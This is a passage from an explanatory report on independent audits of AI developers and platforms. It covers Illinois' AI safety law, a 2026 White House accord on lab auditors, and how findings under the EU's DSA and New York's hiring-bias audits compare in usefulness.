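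The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These include unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer.

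Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden writes that it covers the developer's internal controls and obligations under the Act. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini limit it to the rules on the safety framework, the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. On the narrower reading, the auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported safety incidents on time.

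The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days and send them to the state. Outsiders will therefore see more than a certificate, though perhaps not the evidence behind the most sensitive findings.

Auditors in Illinois may face the same difficulty as those working under the DSA, because the developer writes the framework it is audited against. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge but sets no threshold for a dangerous result. The auditor can confirm that the tests took place, and the law's access rule should let it read the results, but it would still have to decide whether a worrying result broke any promise. The first reports, in 2028 or later, will show how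 auditors deal with this.

#### The White House Accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. In December the companies agreed to these deadlines:

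- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors that AI labs will hire have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The labs may also hire them a month before having minimum standards for the auditors to check. If each lab writes its own standards, six auditors could all reach favourable conclusions that nobody can compare.

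In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors. But the question is reasonable, because the published deadlines include nothing about qualifications, access or publication.

### Which audits have produced more usable findings?

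So far, audits with clear criteria and narrow access have produced more usable findings than audits with vague criteria and wide access. New York's audits have serious faults, but outsiders could find many of them because the law prescribes a calculation and requires employers to publish the numbers. Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the ratios and show how much the missing data mattered. Nobody can similarly recheck EY's statement that YouTube recognises minors with reasonable accuracy.

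The two laws cover different companies and problems, so comparing them provides only weak evidence. Comparing duties within the DSA is more informative, because auditors have the same right of access for each duty. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content what it has decided and how they can challenge the decision. In KPMG's analysis, 43% of the opinions on this duty were negative. A platform that receives such an opinion knows it must send these messages sooner or add the missing information.

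Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. Only 9% of the opinions on its main duty were negative, while 43% were positive with comments, and in 17% the auditors reached no conclusion. In many comments, the auditors asked for better documentation, which would not show whether the measures had reduced any harm. Platforms may comply better with Article 35, which would explain some of the difference, but the auditors had no agreed way to check.

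A precise criterion can also measure the wrong thing. New York's median score is easy to calculate, but recruiters do not use the median as their cutoff. Even if the ratio were well chosen, the supermarket chain would learn from a result of 0.80 only that women reach the interview less often than men. To find out whether the hiring tool causes this by penalising career breaks, an auditor would need to run controlled tests or examine the model and its training data.
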